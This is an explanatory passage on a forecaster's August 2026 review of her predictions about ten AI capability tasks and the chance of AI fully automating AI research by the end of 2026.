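Cotra also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten particular tasks by the end of 2026. For each of five subjects she chose an easier task, with about an 80% chance of success, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence (2026) as of 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol:

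| Subject | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel: not done |
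| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

The mathematics results exceeded Cotra's expectations the most. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, and AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples that formal proof-checking software verified for more than a dozen open research questions. Cotra was inclined to count the harder mathematics task as done in spirit, but others told her that AI agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves.

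She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still be about right. If AI completes the short film task by December but not the birthday party task, and the mathematics paper counts, it will have done four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, the numbers she expected for the whole year.

Cotra had also given a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would automate AI research so fully that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Some other forecasters told her this was a bit high, but in March it again seemed about right to her. In August she was reluctant to raise the probability she gave such extreme outcomes just because AI had reached the smaller milestones early. She had chosen those tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to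 be better at such tasks.
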